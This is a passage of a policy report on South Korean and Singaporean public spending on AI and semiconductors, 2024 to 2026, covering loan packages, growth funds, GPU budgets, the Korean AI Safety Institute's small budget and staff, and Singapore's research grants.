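| AI and three "megaprojects" | September 2026 | ₩21.3tn | 2027 | some share purchases | most of it |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added together to get a total. Korean newspapers converted at about ₩1,330 to the dollar in December 2026, so their dollar figures are about 5% higher than the ones here.

### Cheap loans for chipmakers

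President Yoon Suk Yeol presented the first package on 23 May 2024. The largest part was ₩17 trillion of low-interest loans from the state-owned Korea Development Bank (KDB) for companies investing in chip plants. Another ₩1.1 trillion was for a fund that buys shares in chip designers and in suppliers of parts and equipment, as Jo (2024) reported in *South Korea unveils W26tr support program for chip industry*.

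To make the loans possible, the government planned to invest up to ₩2 trillion in KDB by 2027, half in cash and half in other assets, according to Asia Business Daily's *18 Trillion KRW Financial Package to Boost K-Semiconductor Launches Next Month*. Each won of new capital would support ₩8.5 of lending. Because the government owns the bank, it would lose money on this capital only if borrowers defaulted or the loans earned too little.

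KDB offered large companies 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points off its normal rate, and smaller ones 1.2 to 1.5 points. A large company that borrowed ₩1 trillion would save ₩8–10 billion a year. If KDB lent the full ₩17 trillion, borrowers would save ₩136–255 billion a year in total.

The money that the state would not get back was mainly for research and training, which were to receive more than ₩5 trillion from 2025 to 2027, about a fifth of the package's headline total. The government had spent ₩3 trillion on chip research in the previous three years, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government Announces 'Comprehensive Support Plan for Semiconductor Ecosystem'*, so roughly ₩2 trillion of the ₩5 trillion was an increase. A little under ₩3 trillion of the package remains after the parts described so far, presumably for infrastructure such as the road and water pipes for a giant group of chip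 plants at Yongin, south of Seoul.

Two smaller lending programmes followed in the same year. In July the financial regulator announced ₩3 trillion of KDB loans for AI companies, with interest rates cut by up to 1.2 percentage points (the Financial Services Commission's *Policy Finance Support Worth KRW3.5 Trillion Planned to Promote AI Development* (2024)). In November the government promised chip companies ₩14.3 trillion in loans, insurance and guarantees by 2025, though the headline of SemiMedia's *South Korea to provide $10 billion in low-interest loans* (2024) describes the whole sum as loans. Some of the ₩14.3 trillion is probably KDB money already counted in the May package.

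On 15 April 2025 the government raised the package to ₩33 trillion, citing uncertainty over American trade policy and stronger Chinese competition. The loan programme grew from ₩17 trillion to ₩20 trillion, according to Reuters' *South Korea unveils $23 billion support package for chips*. Capital Brief's *South Korea boosts chip sector with $36 billion support package*, whose headline is evidently in Australian dollars, reports that over ₩4 trillion would come from the treasury by 2026, about 12% of the new ₩33 trillion total. The latest rise in the chip tax credit, which UNCTAD's *Raises corporate tax credit for semiconductor sector* (2025) dates to two weeks earlier, is a separate cost.

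The enlargement also moved some of the companies' costs to the state. According to Verdict, the government offered to pay 70% of the companies' bill for burying the high-voltage lines needed by chip plants at Yongin and nearby Pyeongtaek. This mostly helps Samsung and SK Hynix, which Newsday named as the big investors at the two sites. For sites with more than ₩100 trillion of investment, the government doubled its limit on infrastructure support from ₩50 billion to ₩100 billion, which is still no more than 0.1% of the investment. Small and medium-sized makers of advanced materials, parts and machines were to get a new subsidy.

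### How the National Growth Fund works

The government of Lee Jae Myung, who became president in June 2025, built its industrial policy around a much larger fund, originally set at ₩150 trillion. Half was to come from a new public fund at KDB, which raises money by selling bonds, and half from banks, pension funds, companies and individual savers. The Financial Services Commission's *Government Plans to Set Up National Growth Fund Worth KRW150 Trillion* (2025) lists four ways of using the money: buying shares directly, buying them through other funds, financing infrastructure such as AI data centres, and lending at about 2% interest. The fund covers chips and AI but also vaccines, batteries, defence and other industries.

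KDB asked the state to guarantee the bonds. 류 (2026) reported in *국민성장펀드, 내년 13.5조 집행…첨단산업 투자 본궤도* that KDB expected to sell up to ₩18 trillion of them in 2027. As with other guarantees, most of the state's risk never appears as spending.

The treasury's ₩1 trillion for 2026 carries more risk than the rest because it absorbs losses first. If the treasury puts ₩10 billion into a ₩100 billion investment fund and the fund loses ₩8 billion, the treasury bears the whole loss and private investors lose nothing. If the fund loses ₩30 billion, the treasury loses its ₩10 billion and the other investors share the remaining ₩20 billion. This protection makes the fund attractive to cautious investors, but because of the treasury's added risk, an accountant might reasonably count part of its money as a grant.

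In April 2026 the Financial Services Commission set out how it would invest at least ₩50 trillion over five years. Its *High-tech Industry Investment Worth KRW50 Trillion-plus Planned for Five Years* (2026) assigns ₩35 trillion to funds run jointly with private investors and ₩15 trillion to direct investment. The commission admitted that KDB and the big financial groups tended to choose companies for their finances and neglected their technology, and it promised to bring in venture capital firms to help find better companies. Home-grown AI was one of six new areas for investment.

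One deal from November 2026 shows how the money fits together. A company set up by Hyundai Motor Group will buy about 20,000 GPUs, the chips that train AI models, and rent them to Hyundai, Kia and other members of the group for work on self-driving cars and robots. 도 (2026), in *국민성장펀드, 현대차·대한항공 첨단사업 지원⋯총 4.3조 승인*, gives the sources of its ₩2.2 trillion:

| ₩ billion | Hyundai group | Public fund at KDB | Private lenders |
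|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shares | 224.8 | 216.0 | – |
| Loans | – | 1,000.0 | 763.3 |

The public fund supplies 55% of the money, none of it as grants. If Hyundai pays 2% interest on the public loan and would otherwise have paid a bank 4%, it saves ₩20 billion a year. The official total for the deal also includes ₩224.8 billion from Hyundai's own companies, so the fund's announced approvals overstate its contribution.

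By late November those approvals had reached ₩28.3 trillion, close to the year's target of ₩30 trillion. Payments come after approval, and KDB expected to pay out ₩13.5 trillion in 2027 on projects approved in 2026 and 2027. By August the government was enlarging the whole fund to ₩200 trillion. In December the regulator said it would put over ₩10 trillion into AI-related industries in 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors* (2026), which uses a different English name for the fund. That amount is about as large as the 2026 AI budget, but it consists of loans and investments, so the two added together would be a poor measure of public spending.

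### The 2026 AI budget and 260,000 GPUs

MSIT, the science ministry, told President Lee in December 2025 that the government would spend ₩9.9 trillion on AI in 2026, nearly triple the 2025 amount. That implies spending of a little over ₩3.3 trillion in 2025. The ministry also planned to start building a National AI Computing Center and to secure 260,000 advanced GPUs, according to MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025).

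MLex doesn't say how many of the 260,000 GPUs the state would buy rather than companies, but the state can't have meant to buy them all from its 2026 AI budget. If the whole ₩2.2 trillion goes on Hyundai's 20,000 GPUs, they cost about ₩110 million each. At that price, 260,000 would cost almost ₩29 trillion, and the government's entire 2026 AI budget would buy only about 90,000, or a third of the total. Companies would have to buy most of them, or the state would have to spread its purchases over many years.

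The state's next purchase looks far more expensive. 서 (2026) reported in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* that MSIT's budget proposal for 2027 includes ₩3.85 trillion for 10,000 GPUs of the Vera Rubin class, Nvidia's new generation. That is ₩385 million, or $275,000, per GPU, three and a half times the Hyundai figure. Newer chips cost more, but the difference is so large that the ministry has probably included servers, networks and other equipment. Without a breakdown, it is hard to tell whether the state is paying a good price.

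Access depends on which programme pays for the machines:

| GPUs | Public money | Who uses them |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 of the Vera Rubin class | ₩3.85tn in the 2027 proposal | developers of a leading Korean AI model |
| about 2,000 rented Nvidia B200s | part of ₩250bn in the 2027 proposal | the public, through chatbots and AI agents |
| about 20,000 at Hyundai's new company | ₩1.2tn in loans and shares | Hyundai group companies, which pay rent |

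In August 2026 the ministry chose three groups of companies, including Kakao, SK Telecom and KT, to run its programme for the public, "AI for Everyone". They must use Korean models. An MSIT official said the rented GPUs could serve about 10 million people a day. At ₩250 billion a year, that is ₩25,000 ($18) a year per daily user, which is cheap if that many people use the service.

MLex does not report the computing centre's owner, cost or terms of use. If the state owns the centre, it pays the full cost but can reserve computing time for universities and startups. If private companies own most of it, the state pays less, but the owners will want customers who can afford commercial prices.

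### Five companies compete to build a Korean model

MSIT selected five companies to develop a South Korean foundation model. It wants the model to rank among the ten best in the world and plans to release it as open source. The ministry evaluates the companies in rounds, dropping some each time and giving more GPUs and other support to those that remain. It has scheduled the third evaluation for early 2027.

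A contest keeps the state from committing everything to one company too early, but critics complained that choosing the winner took too long and that the early rounds spread scarce GPUs over so many teams that none had enough to keep up with the leading foreign developers. The ministry has partly accepted this criticism. For 2027 it proposed ₩5.6 trillion for the best models and related technology, and it intends to connect the contest to this larger project after the third evaluation. Besides the ₩3.85 trillion for GPUs, the money includes ₩800 billion for about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of high-quality training data. That is about ₩0.8 a token, so the ministry must be planning to do more than copy text from the web.

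Neither MLex nor 서 mentions a safety test among the evaluations. Performance is clearly the main goal, and it is uncertain whether a company could be eliminated for an unsafe model. Open release makes safety testing more important, because developers can't recall copies of their models and some users may remove the safeguards. MSIT does plan to fund AI that detects and defends against hacking, which might protect South Korea from other people's models but wouldn't show whether its own are safe.

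### The 2027 budget

The cabinet approved a ₩820.9 trillion budget proposal for 2027 on 1 September 2026. It included ₩21.3 trillion for three "megaprojects": semiconductors, AI data centres and physical AI. *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget* (Jun, 2026) reports a 97.2% increase from 2026, which puts that year's figure at about ₩10.8 trillion. *President highlights growth fund as he seeks parliamentary backing for record budget* (Yi, 2026) describes the same ₩21.3 trillion as funding for "AI and three megaprojects", so it probably includes the new GPUs.

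MSIT's share of the AI spending was ₩9.4 trillion, up 84.3%. The ministry said this was 57% of the whole government's planned AI spending, which implies a total of about ₩16.5 trillion, two thirds more than the ₩9.9 trillion for 2026. The ₩21.3 trillion overlaps with this total, but it also includes the chip plants and leaves out much of the spending on AI services and education.

The National Assembly passed the budget on 2 December, the legal deadline, by 181 votes to 34 with 36 abstentions. Members cut ₩6.2 trillion and added ₩10.3 trillion, bringing the budget to ₩825 trillion (박, 2026, *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*). The ₩21.3 trillion figure comes from the proposal and may have changed slightly in these negotiations. The Assembly cut research spending across all fields by only about ₩75 billion, to ₩39.4 trillion, of which ₩4.0 trillion is for AI (정, 2026, *내년 정부 연구개발(R&D)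 예산, 39조4000억 확정*).

The special law on semiconductors is backed by a new special account, which starts in 2027 with ₩2.6 trillion ($1.9 billion). The industry ministry controls ₩2.1 trillion of it and will spend it on chip research, infrastructure for clusters of plants, and support for the companies that move in, according to 박 (2026), in *산업부 내년 예산 13.4조 '역대 최대'…반도체·자원안보 강화*. A separate account makes chip support easier to track from year to year and harder to divert to other purposes. The ministry has ₩1.5 trillion for a new chip cluster in the south-west, probably from the same account.

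It also has ₩700 billion for special grants to large companies that invest outside the Seoul area. In August the governing party said the state would pay a considerable part of these companies' equipment costs (라 (2026), in *내년 예산 800조...당정, '반도체 특별회계' 만든다*). The grants are open to other industries too, but for chipmakers they are the closest South Korea has come to Japan's grants for factories. Some other support is capital that the government puts into the state's electricity and water companies and may recover.

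In August the industry ministry promised to speed up ₩1,600 trillion of investment in the three megaprojects, as 안 (2026) reported in *[하반기 업무보고]산업부, 1600조 메가프로젝트 속도전…'산업자원안보기금' 신설해 공급망 사수*. That is almost twice the national budget, so nearly all of it must come from companies over many years. The ₩21.3 trillion for 2027 is 1.3% of the total. Half of the total is for chips in the south-west. The government is also preparing a law on special zones that would lift 300 regulations at once. The law would apply to every industry in a zone, not just chips, according to Financial News's *반도체 추가세수로 기금 신설…메가프로젝트 재원으로 쓴다* (2026).

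### Who should benefit from the chip boom

The government could afford this spending because chip companies were making so much money. It expected ₩162.3 trillion of additional tax revenue in 2027, mostly thanks to them, which it proposed to put into a new Future Fund. The Future Fund is financed by taxes, unlike the National Growth Fund, which borrows. It will probably start with at least ₩200 trillion, according to The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026). Some industrial spending will come from the Future Fund instead of the ministries' own budgets. The industry ministry's 2027 budget is ₩13.4 trillion without its Future Fund projects and ₩14.3 trillion with them.

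In 2024, critics objected that the chip package would help only the big conglomerates. Yoon replied that small and medium-sized firms would make up more than 70% of the beneficiaries and that "semiconductors are livelihoods", because growing chipmakers would hire people and pay more tax. The 70% is a share of companies, not of money, and a hundred suppliers could easily borrow less than Samsung needs for one plant. The lower interest rates for smaller firms are stronger evidence that the package would help them too.

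The chipmakers, by contrast, complained that they weren't getting direct subsidies like those in Japan, the United States and Europe. Finance minister Choi Sang-mok answered that such subsidies were for countries building an industry from scratch, and that South Korea's tax credits had much the same effect. His argument makes sense for Samsung and SK Hynix, but it is harder to reconcile with the supplier subsidy the government announced eleven months later or the regional grants in the 2027 budget.

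Aid to profitable companies became harder to defend as the boom continued. In March 2026 the government relaxed the National Growth Fund's limits for very large projects, which made almost unlimited finance possible for Samsung and SK Hynix, according to 류 (2026), in *150조 국민성장펀드, D램 등 '메가 프로젝트' 한도 빗장 풀었다*. Companies whose taxes could fill a ₩162 trillion fund can presumably borrow from ordinary banks. The government argues that South Korea's growth has nearly stalled, its workforce is shrinking and its rivals subsidise too. Those are good reasons to want more chip plants, but they don't show that cheap loans lead companies to build plants they wouldn't have built anyway. The loans do cost the state little, though, if the companies repay them.

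In August 2026 the opposition accused the government of showing off with money that the chip industry had earned. It also objected that the Future Fund would be partly outside the Assembly's control and would harm local government finances, as Financial News reported in *슈퍼예산에 미래기금까지 '대규모 투자'..野 "반도체 번 돈으로 생색"* (2026). It wanted the government to pay off debt instead. Budget minister Park Hong-geun replied that the fund would keep the government from using up the windfall on temporary spending and steady the budget when tax revenue fell. Revenue could fall soon, since the windfalls may end from 2029, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea’s 2027 budget aims to spread chip gains* (2026). The fund would help then if it had saved most of its money, but it would be much less useful if it had committed the money to chip clusters, because a slump in chips would cut tax revenue and the value of those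 investments at the same time.

The two sides compromised on the day of the vote. The fund went ahead, but the Assembly cut its planned 2027 spending from ₩45.4 trillion to ₩39 trillion and allowed the government to use any surplus to repay bonds. According to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026), the government may change up to 20% of the fund's spending without asking the Assembly, rather than the 30% it had wanted. If that limit applies to the full ₩39 trillion, the government can redirect ₩7.8 trillion on its own, which is more than three quarters of the entire 2026 AI budget.

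## The budget and staff of South Korea's AI Safety Institute, 2025 and 2026

South Korea's AI safety institute has a 2026 budget of ₩8.9 billion (about $6.4 million) and six people who test AI models. Lee Jeong-heon, a National Assembly member from the governing Democratic Party, obtained both figures from the science ministry (MSIT) and the institute, as 김 (2026) reported in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*. The institute's budget equals less than 0.2% of the ministry's AI budget for the year, which was about ₩5.1 trillion.

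### A sharp rise, to ₩8.9 billion

In October 2025 the institute's director, Kim Myuhng-joo, expected much more money in 2026. Kim planned to spend it on testing capacity and on closer partnerships with groups such as Scale AI, an American company that supplies training data and evaluates models (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). Kim also said that safety institutes worldwide were turning from theoretical dangers to malicious uses of AI, such as cyberattacks.

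Lee's figures, as 김 reports them, cover only 2026, so they don't show how much the budget rose. It tripled if the institute had ₩3 billion in 2025, and grew by half if it had ₩6 billion.

In 2024, South Korea pledged $7.2 million over four years for research on AI-generated content. That is about ₩2.5 billion a year, more than a quarter of the institute's 2026 budget of ₩8.9 billion. The budget may already include this money, because the research is part of the institute's own programme. The yearly total is therefore between ₩8.9 billion and ₩11.4 billion.

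Lee's office set the institute beside three others:

| | Budget | Multiple of the Korean budget | Staff | Planned staff |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Korea AISI | ₩8.9bn | 1 | 6 technical testers | – |
| American centre | about ₩23.2bn | 2.6 | 34 | 80 |
| Japan AISI | over ₩80bn | 9 | 31 | 60 in 2026, 200 in the long term |
| UK AISI | about ₩121.6bn | 13.7 | about 200, over 100 of them technical | – |

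The comparison makes South Korea look worse than it is in two ways. Japan's budget figure is a one-off ¥8.8 billion, and not all of it goes to Japan AISI. The previous year's ¥380 million was well under half of the Korean institute's current budget. South Korea's staff figure of six counts only technical testers, while the American and Japanese figures cover many other jobs. The fair comparison is with Britain's more than 100 technical staff.

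The gap with Britain may be wider than Japanese officials thought. At the exchange rates used here, ₩121.6 billion is about £65 million. If that is a yearly budget, as the comparison with South Korea's budget implies, it is more than four times the average that Japan's Cabinet Office figures suggest.

### Five servers

Kim wanted to buy testing capacity first. By September 2026 the institute was using five GPU servers, two of them rented from a private cloud company. Such servers often hold eight chips each, which would make about 40 in total.

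Other public programmes are much better equipped. According to the OECD's policy database, the ministry for small businesses secured 264 Nvidia B200 chips in 2025 for startups and small companies to use for free. MSIT put about ₩1.46 trillion that year into 13,000 chips for cloud companies to run, or ₩112 million each. At that price, the safety institute's entire 2026 budget would buy 79 chips and leave no money for staff.

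Lee's office said the five servers were too few to properly test models with trillions of parameters. A model with one trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte of memory even at one byte per parameter. Many eight-chip servers have less memory than that, so one copy of the model could occupy two of the institute's five machines.

The tests are also getting longer. Testers used to only have to give a model a fixed list of questions and grade its answers. To find out whether an AI agent could carry out a cyberattack, they have to let it look for a weakness in a simulated system, break in and try to reach a target, and then repeat the exercise several times. Kim described this change in an interview shortly before the institute's second anniversary and said it was increasing the need for computing power and money (김 (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*).

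Kim has asked the government for a test facility cut off from outside networks, so that an AI agent that misbehaves during a test can't damage other systems. The institute would equip it with GPUs and testing tools and let Korean companies use it too. As of November 2026 this was still a request. MSIT could meet part of the need without increasing the safety budget by reserving some of the 10,000 new GPUs it plans to acquire in 2027. One per cent would be 100 GPUs, probably more than twice what the institute has today, although they would have to be inside the sealed facility for the riskiest tests.

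Some of the extra capacity exists. When 정 (2026) visited the institute for *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, its staff demonstrated a platform for testing the safety of models. The institute has also run the safety evaluation in MSIT's contest to build a Korean foundation model. Kim did not say whether a company could be eliminated for failing that evaluation.

### Seven people in the evaluation office

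The institute was meant to grow from eight people to about 30. In September 2026, its evaluation office had seven people. One dealt with law and standards, and the other six ran models themselves to test whether the models could help with hacking, give out dangerous biological information, or get around their developers' safeguards.

Lee's published figures cover only the seven people in the evaluation office, not the policy and technology divisions, and don't show how many of the seven are ETRI employees. To have reached 30 staff, the institute would need 23 people outside the evaluation office, which would be strange for a body whose main purpose is testing.

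The budget is probably not what keeps the team so small. If each employee costs ₩140 million a year, the equivalent of the ¥15 million assumed earlier for Japan, thirty people would cost ₩4.2 billion. That is a little under half of the 2026 budget, and the share would be smaller if ETRI pays some of the salaries from its own funds. A hundred people would cost ₩14 billion, more than the whole budget.

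Finding staff may be harder. The institute recruits through ETRI's website, where its careers page, *AISI Career*, lists the skills it needs: attacking and benchmarking language models, experience in safety-critical fields such as nuclear systems and healthcare, and enough English for technical discussions. Few Koreans have been trained for this combination. Park Ji-hwan, who heads the AI testing company ThinkforBL, told 김 that the country has public programmes to train AI, chip and security specialists but none for AI trustworthiness. His complaint is plausible, though his company sells such training and would benefit from a public programme.

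Low pay has hurt another part of MSIT. In July 2026 the ministry set up a unit to build public AI services in-house, and advertised 26 posts for specialists from the private sector. It chose 11 people, four of whom dropped out, as 서 (2026) reported in *"개발자도 안 뽑히고 사업도 중복"…야당, AI혁신추진단 내년 예산 전액 삭감 추진*. The normal salary ceiling for 23 of the posts was below ₩100 million (about $71,000). AI developers with more than 12 years' experience earned ₩107 million on average in early 2025, and some at large companies make ₩200 million with bonuses.

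The safety institute doesn't have quite the same problem, because ETRI is a research institute whose employees are not on the civil service pay scale. By June 2024 the government had also relaxed the rules for public research institutes, which made it easier for them to hire well-known people. ETRI's president, Bang Seung-chan, hinted at the time that the first director might be Ha Jung-woo, then head of Naver Cloud's AI centre (Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute*). The job went to Kim instead. But flexible hiring rules are of limited use if the salary is still far below what a private company would pay.

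The institute's location in Pangyo should help, since many of the country's software companies are nearby, but those companies also compete with it for staff.

Kim wants private firms to do much of the testing to make up for the shortage. The institute can't do every safety evaluation, Kim said, and checking whether a model helps people make dangerous chemicals takes different expertise from checking whether it makes teenagers addicted. Firms would specialise in such fields, and the institute would help them reach an international standard. This could allow many more tests at little public cost, but it would also make the institute dependent on firms paid by the companies whose products they test.

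### What the AI Basic Act changed

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which merged 19 bills, on 26 December 2024, a month after the institute opened. The law took effect in January 2026. According to the OECD's database, it provides for an AI safety institute, a national AI committee and a master plan for AI. It also supports the industry with research funding, data infrastructure and help for small firms, and sets transparency, safety and accountability duties for high-risk and generative AI.

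The institute had been running for more than a year before it got a basis in law. That basis makes it harder for a later government to close the institute quietly, but it did not make the institute a regulator. Kim said in November 2026 that the institute neither approves nor blocks releases. It supplies evidence about the risks, and companies and the government decide whether to release a model or limit what it can do.

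A developer can have safety duties under the Act, but the institute has no assured way to examine the developer's newest model before release. Ten months after the Act took effect, Kim said getting this access was still a task ahead, because companies don't let the institute test their models just because it would like to. Kim wants to obtain access through diplomacy and rule changes. This lack of access matters most for foreign developers, which have less reason than Kakao or Naver to stay on good terms with a Korean public body.

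Meanwhile, the institute's workload has grown. It plans to open a website, in early 2027 at the earliest, where people can report harm from AI and get information or a referral to the right agency. On 12 November 2026, the institute and MSIT launched a group of 80 volunteers who report errors and dangers they come across. The institute has to verify these reports before using them in its research or passing them to companies. Kim announced that the institute was also preparing a Korean edition of the International AI Safety Report with 26 domestic cases, according to KDI's *'2026 International AI Safety Report' Presentation and Discussion Event Held* (2026).

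Kim wants the institute's role after accidents to grow further. To work out whether a user or an AI system was at fault, investigators would need logs of what the user told the system to do and what it then did. Kim proposed procedures for getting this information even when an accident abroad harms people in South Korea. This work is useful but quite different from attacking a model in a laboratory, and staff who do one have less time for the other.

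### Little of the new AI money is for safety

The institute's budget rose sharply in the Act's first year, so its new legal status did come with some money. The plans for 2027 are less generous. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reports a breakdown of MSIT's proposed AI budget obtained by Lee Ju-hee, another Democratic member of the Assembly. The proposal sets aside ₩27.4 billion (about $20 million) for safety and trust. That sum covers evaluations, red teaming, measures against deepfakes, and assessments of AI's ethics and social impact, so the institute can expect only part of it.

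| MSIT's AI budget | Safety and trust | Performance and infrastructure | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2024 | – | – | 1 to 36 |
| 2026, worked out from the growth rates | about ₩20bn | about ₩2,850bn | about 1 to 140 |
| 2027 proposal | ₩27.4bn | ₩6,149bn | 1 to 224 |

The ministry classified no spending as safety spending in 2023, so safety money has grown in every comparison the table allows. The 36% rise proposed for 2027 would be large for most public bodies, and looks small only beside the 116% rise proposed for models, chips and data. For every extra won for safety in 2027, the ministry proposed about 450 extra won for performance and infrastructure.

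The institute's absolute budget is a better guide to what it can do than ratios like these, because chips cost far more than tests and safety work need not grow in step with GPU prices. If the budget rose by the same 36%, it would reach about ₩12.1 billion in 2027, enough for some more testers and a few servers but probably not for a sealed test facility as well.

That is an illustration, not a published budget. 서's account of the September proposal gives no separate sum for the institute, and neither does *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026), which covers the budget the Assembly passed on 2 December. The Assembly kept MSIT's AI total at ₩9.4 trillion, so any extra safety money would have had to come from other AI projects.

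At a hearing in October, lawmakers pressed the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, about the imbalance. The ministry is to announce AI safety measures in December, according to Edaily's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026). The Assembly has already settled the budget, so unless the measures are cheap, the ministry will have to pay for them with money approved for other purposes or ask for a supplementary budget, as it did in 2026.

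### Should the institute leave ETRI?

Lee Jeong-heon wants the Assembly to amend the AI Basic Act to make the institute legally independent, with its own budget and control over hiring. Lee believes an affiliate of ETRI can't recruit enough experts or evaluate AI independently. Asia Business Daily had already raised the staffing complaint on the day the institute opened. ETRI's organisation chart lists the institute beside the laboratories for computing, telecommunications and virtual reality, so its director has to compete with them for posts and money.

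An independent institute could set salaries to suit the few specialists it needs and publish test results without permission from a parent body that itself develops AI. If it had its own budget line, any cut would be public.

Separating from ETRI would also have drawbacks. The institute would need its own accountants, lawyers and personnel office, which is a lot of overhead for a staff of 30 or fewer, and it would lose easy access to ETRI's researchers. Reorganising would take months, while six people are already trying to keep up with new models. The institute would still depend on MSIT if the ministry, which pays for Korean AI models, went on proposing its budget.

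Legal form may not be the main obstacle. Kim considers the British institute the most advanced in evaluation, yet it is part of a government ministry. It has a large budget, competitive pay and early access to models, and Lee's office says it also has priority use of £1.5 billion worth of national computing resources. South Korea could give its institute a budget line, higher pay and a share of the state's GPUs while leaving it inside ETRI, which would be faster than setting up a new agency. Lee's amendment would be more useful if it also dealt with access to models, which a separate budget and control over hiring would not provide.

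## Singapore's AI spending and its money for AI safety, 2024 to 2026

In February 2026, Singaporean member of parliament He Ting Ru asked how the government would divide more than S$1 billion (about $770 million) for public AI research. The digital ministry, MDDI (2026), replied that "we generally do not disclose precise allocations". South Korean lawmakers, by contrast, learned their safety institute's budget when they asked for it.

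The sums Singapore publishes for AI and chips are large and round, and several overlap. The institute gives one figure for safety, a S$50 million grant that began in 2022, much of which is for other work.

### Three announcements of S$1 billion

Lawrence Wong, then deputy prime minister, launched National AI Strategy 2.0 in December 2023. In his budget speech of 16 February 2024, he announced more than S$1 billion for the strategy over five years, covering compute, talent and industry development, according to MDDI's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) initiatives launched to uplift Singapore's economic potential*.

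Two weeks later Josephine Teo, the minister in charge, told parliament about S$500 million for AI computing power. The government hoped it would attract AI companies to Singapore and encourage local firms to look for useful data of their own. Techgoondu (2024) reported that this was about half of the S$1 billion Wong had already announced. EDB, the state agency that works to attract foreign investors, also describes Teo's announcements as a breakdown of that sum.

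The breakdown included more than S$20 million to train AI specialists, whose number the government wants to triple to at least 15,000. *Architecting Singapore's Digital Future* (2025), the annual report of the digital agency IMDA, lists S$20 million over three years for AI scholarships and overseas internships, which is probably the same money. After compute and training, roughly S$480 million is left for industry and other uses.

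The second S$1 billion, which Teo announced on 24 January 2026, is for research over the five years from 2025 to 2030. MDDI's *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026) calls it an additional investment. It comes from the state's five-year research plans, RIE2025 and RIE2030, and follows more than S$500 million for 2019 to 2023, as Lee (2026) reported in *Singapore to invest $1 billion over 5 years*. Average funding therefore rose from about S$100 million a year to S$200 million, though neither period covers 2024.

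The two programmes appear to be funded separately, although both pay for talent and they overlap for about four years. The research plan supports basic AI research, applied work in fields such as manufacturing and health, and training for everyone from school pupils to professors. It will also continue a scheme for visiting professors from abroad. One of the scheme's eight projects so far is developing AI models for designing proteins that deliver drugs.

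In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore AI Research Week* (Teo, 2026), Teo asked how to judge the plan. She answered that good results would come from a lively, close-knit research community, and pointed to that week's 40 events, many of them fully booked. This standard is much harder to check than METI's sales target for Japanese chips.

In May 2026, MDDI's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026) restated the January commitment of S$1 billion for research without adding to it.

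Only the chip research half of the third S$1 billion is relevant here. In March 2025 the state research agency A*STAR said it would invest about S$500 million in a chip research plant and another S$500 million in biomedical research facilities, according to Mothership's *New S$500 million semiconductor R&D facility to open in Tampines* (2025).

### Supercomputers and electricity

The National Research Foundation, which runs the five-year research plans, is also paying for a new supercomputer. In October 2024 it promised the National Supercomputing Centre S$270 million, according to NSCC Singapore's *New S$270 Million Grant to Boost National Supercomputing Infrastructure* (2024). Chia (2024) reported that the money would last three years and followed S$200 million in 2019. Some of it will pay for training, because Singapore has too few specialists who can operate such machines.

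The grant is probably separate from the S$500 million for compute, since one comes from the research foundation and the other from the strategy's budget. But both pay for computers that run AI, so a small risk of double counting remains. The ministry's May 2026 update names the ASPIRE 2B supercomputer as a source of computing power for local researchers, and the grant is presumably paying for that machine.

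Electricity may limit Singapore's AI plans more than money does. Teo said the country already had one of the densest concentrations of data centres in the region and was making room for up to 50% more capacity. According to IMDA's annual report, the first step was at least 300 megawatts, an increase of more than a third. The ministry has since planned a second round in which companies apply to build. Permission to build a data centre is valuable support because few companies can get it, but it costs the treasury little and so does not appear in spending totals.

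Singapore also develops its own language models, though on a much smaller scale than Japan and South Korea. AI Singapore, a national programme, makes one open-source family, SEA-LION, and A*STAR makes another, MERaLiON. Both specialise in the languages and cultures of Southeast Asia. Teo praised them in her speech but did not say what they had cost.

### The 2026 budget: tax relief instead of a headline sum

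The 2026 budget has no new total for AI spending. Its measures, listed in Singapore Budget's *Harnessing AI As A Strategic Advantage* (2026), mostly help companies and workers use the technology. The government set up a National AI Council, chaired by Prime Minister Wong, and promised national projects in manufacturing, transport and trade links, finance and healthcare. It pays up to half the cost of approved AI software for small and medium-sized firms. Citizens who finish certain AI courses get six months of free access to premium AI tools.

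The measure with the least predictable cost is a tax deduction that lets companies deduct 400% of their AI spending, on up to S$50,000 of spending a year, for two tax years. A company that spends the full S$50,000 takes S$200,000 off its taxable profit, which saves it S$34,000 at Singapore's 17% corporate tax rate. An ordinary deduction would save it S$8,500, so the measure costs the state an extra S$25,500.

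The cost to the state is as open-ended as that of South Korea's chip credit, because it depends on how many companies claim. The state would give up about S$204 million a year if 8,000 companies claimed the maximum, as much as the research plan costs in an average year, but less than S$13 million if only 500 did.

### Chips: research plants and company investment

The chip industry contributes close to 7% of Singapore's economic output, according to EDB (2026). Most of the government funding that has been published goes to shared research facilities rather than commercial factories like those in Kumamoto.

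In 2024 the government announced a S$180 million centre where companies and researchers can use chipmaking equipment, build prototypes and produce small batches. EDB quotes Tan See Leng, the minister in charge of science, explaining that a single machine or cleanroom can cost millions, which keeps newcomers out. The centre also trains researchers and gives companies access to inventions from A*STAR and the public universities.

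The S$500 million research plant announced in 2025 belongs to the National Semiconductor Translation and Innovation Centre and will be in Tampines, eastern Singapore. Mothership reported that small firms and startups would benefit most. In March 2026 Tan presented a further S$800 million programme for chip research, meant to turn research into products and attract more advanced manufacturing. The programme will bring together the national centre's work, so the government may have already announced some of the money. Tan also mentioned another S$60 million in connection with the national centres.

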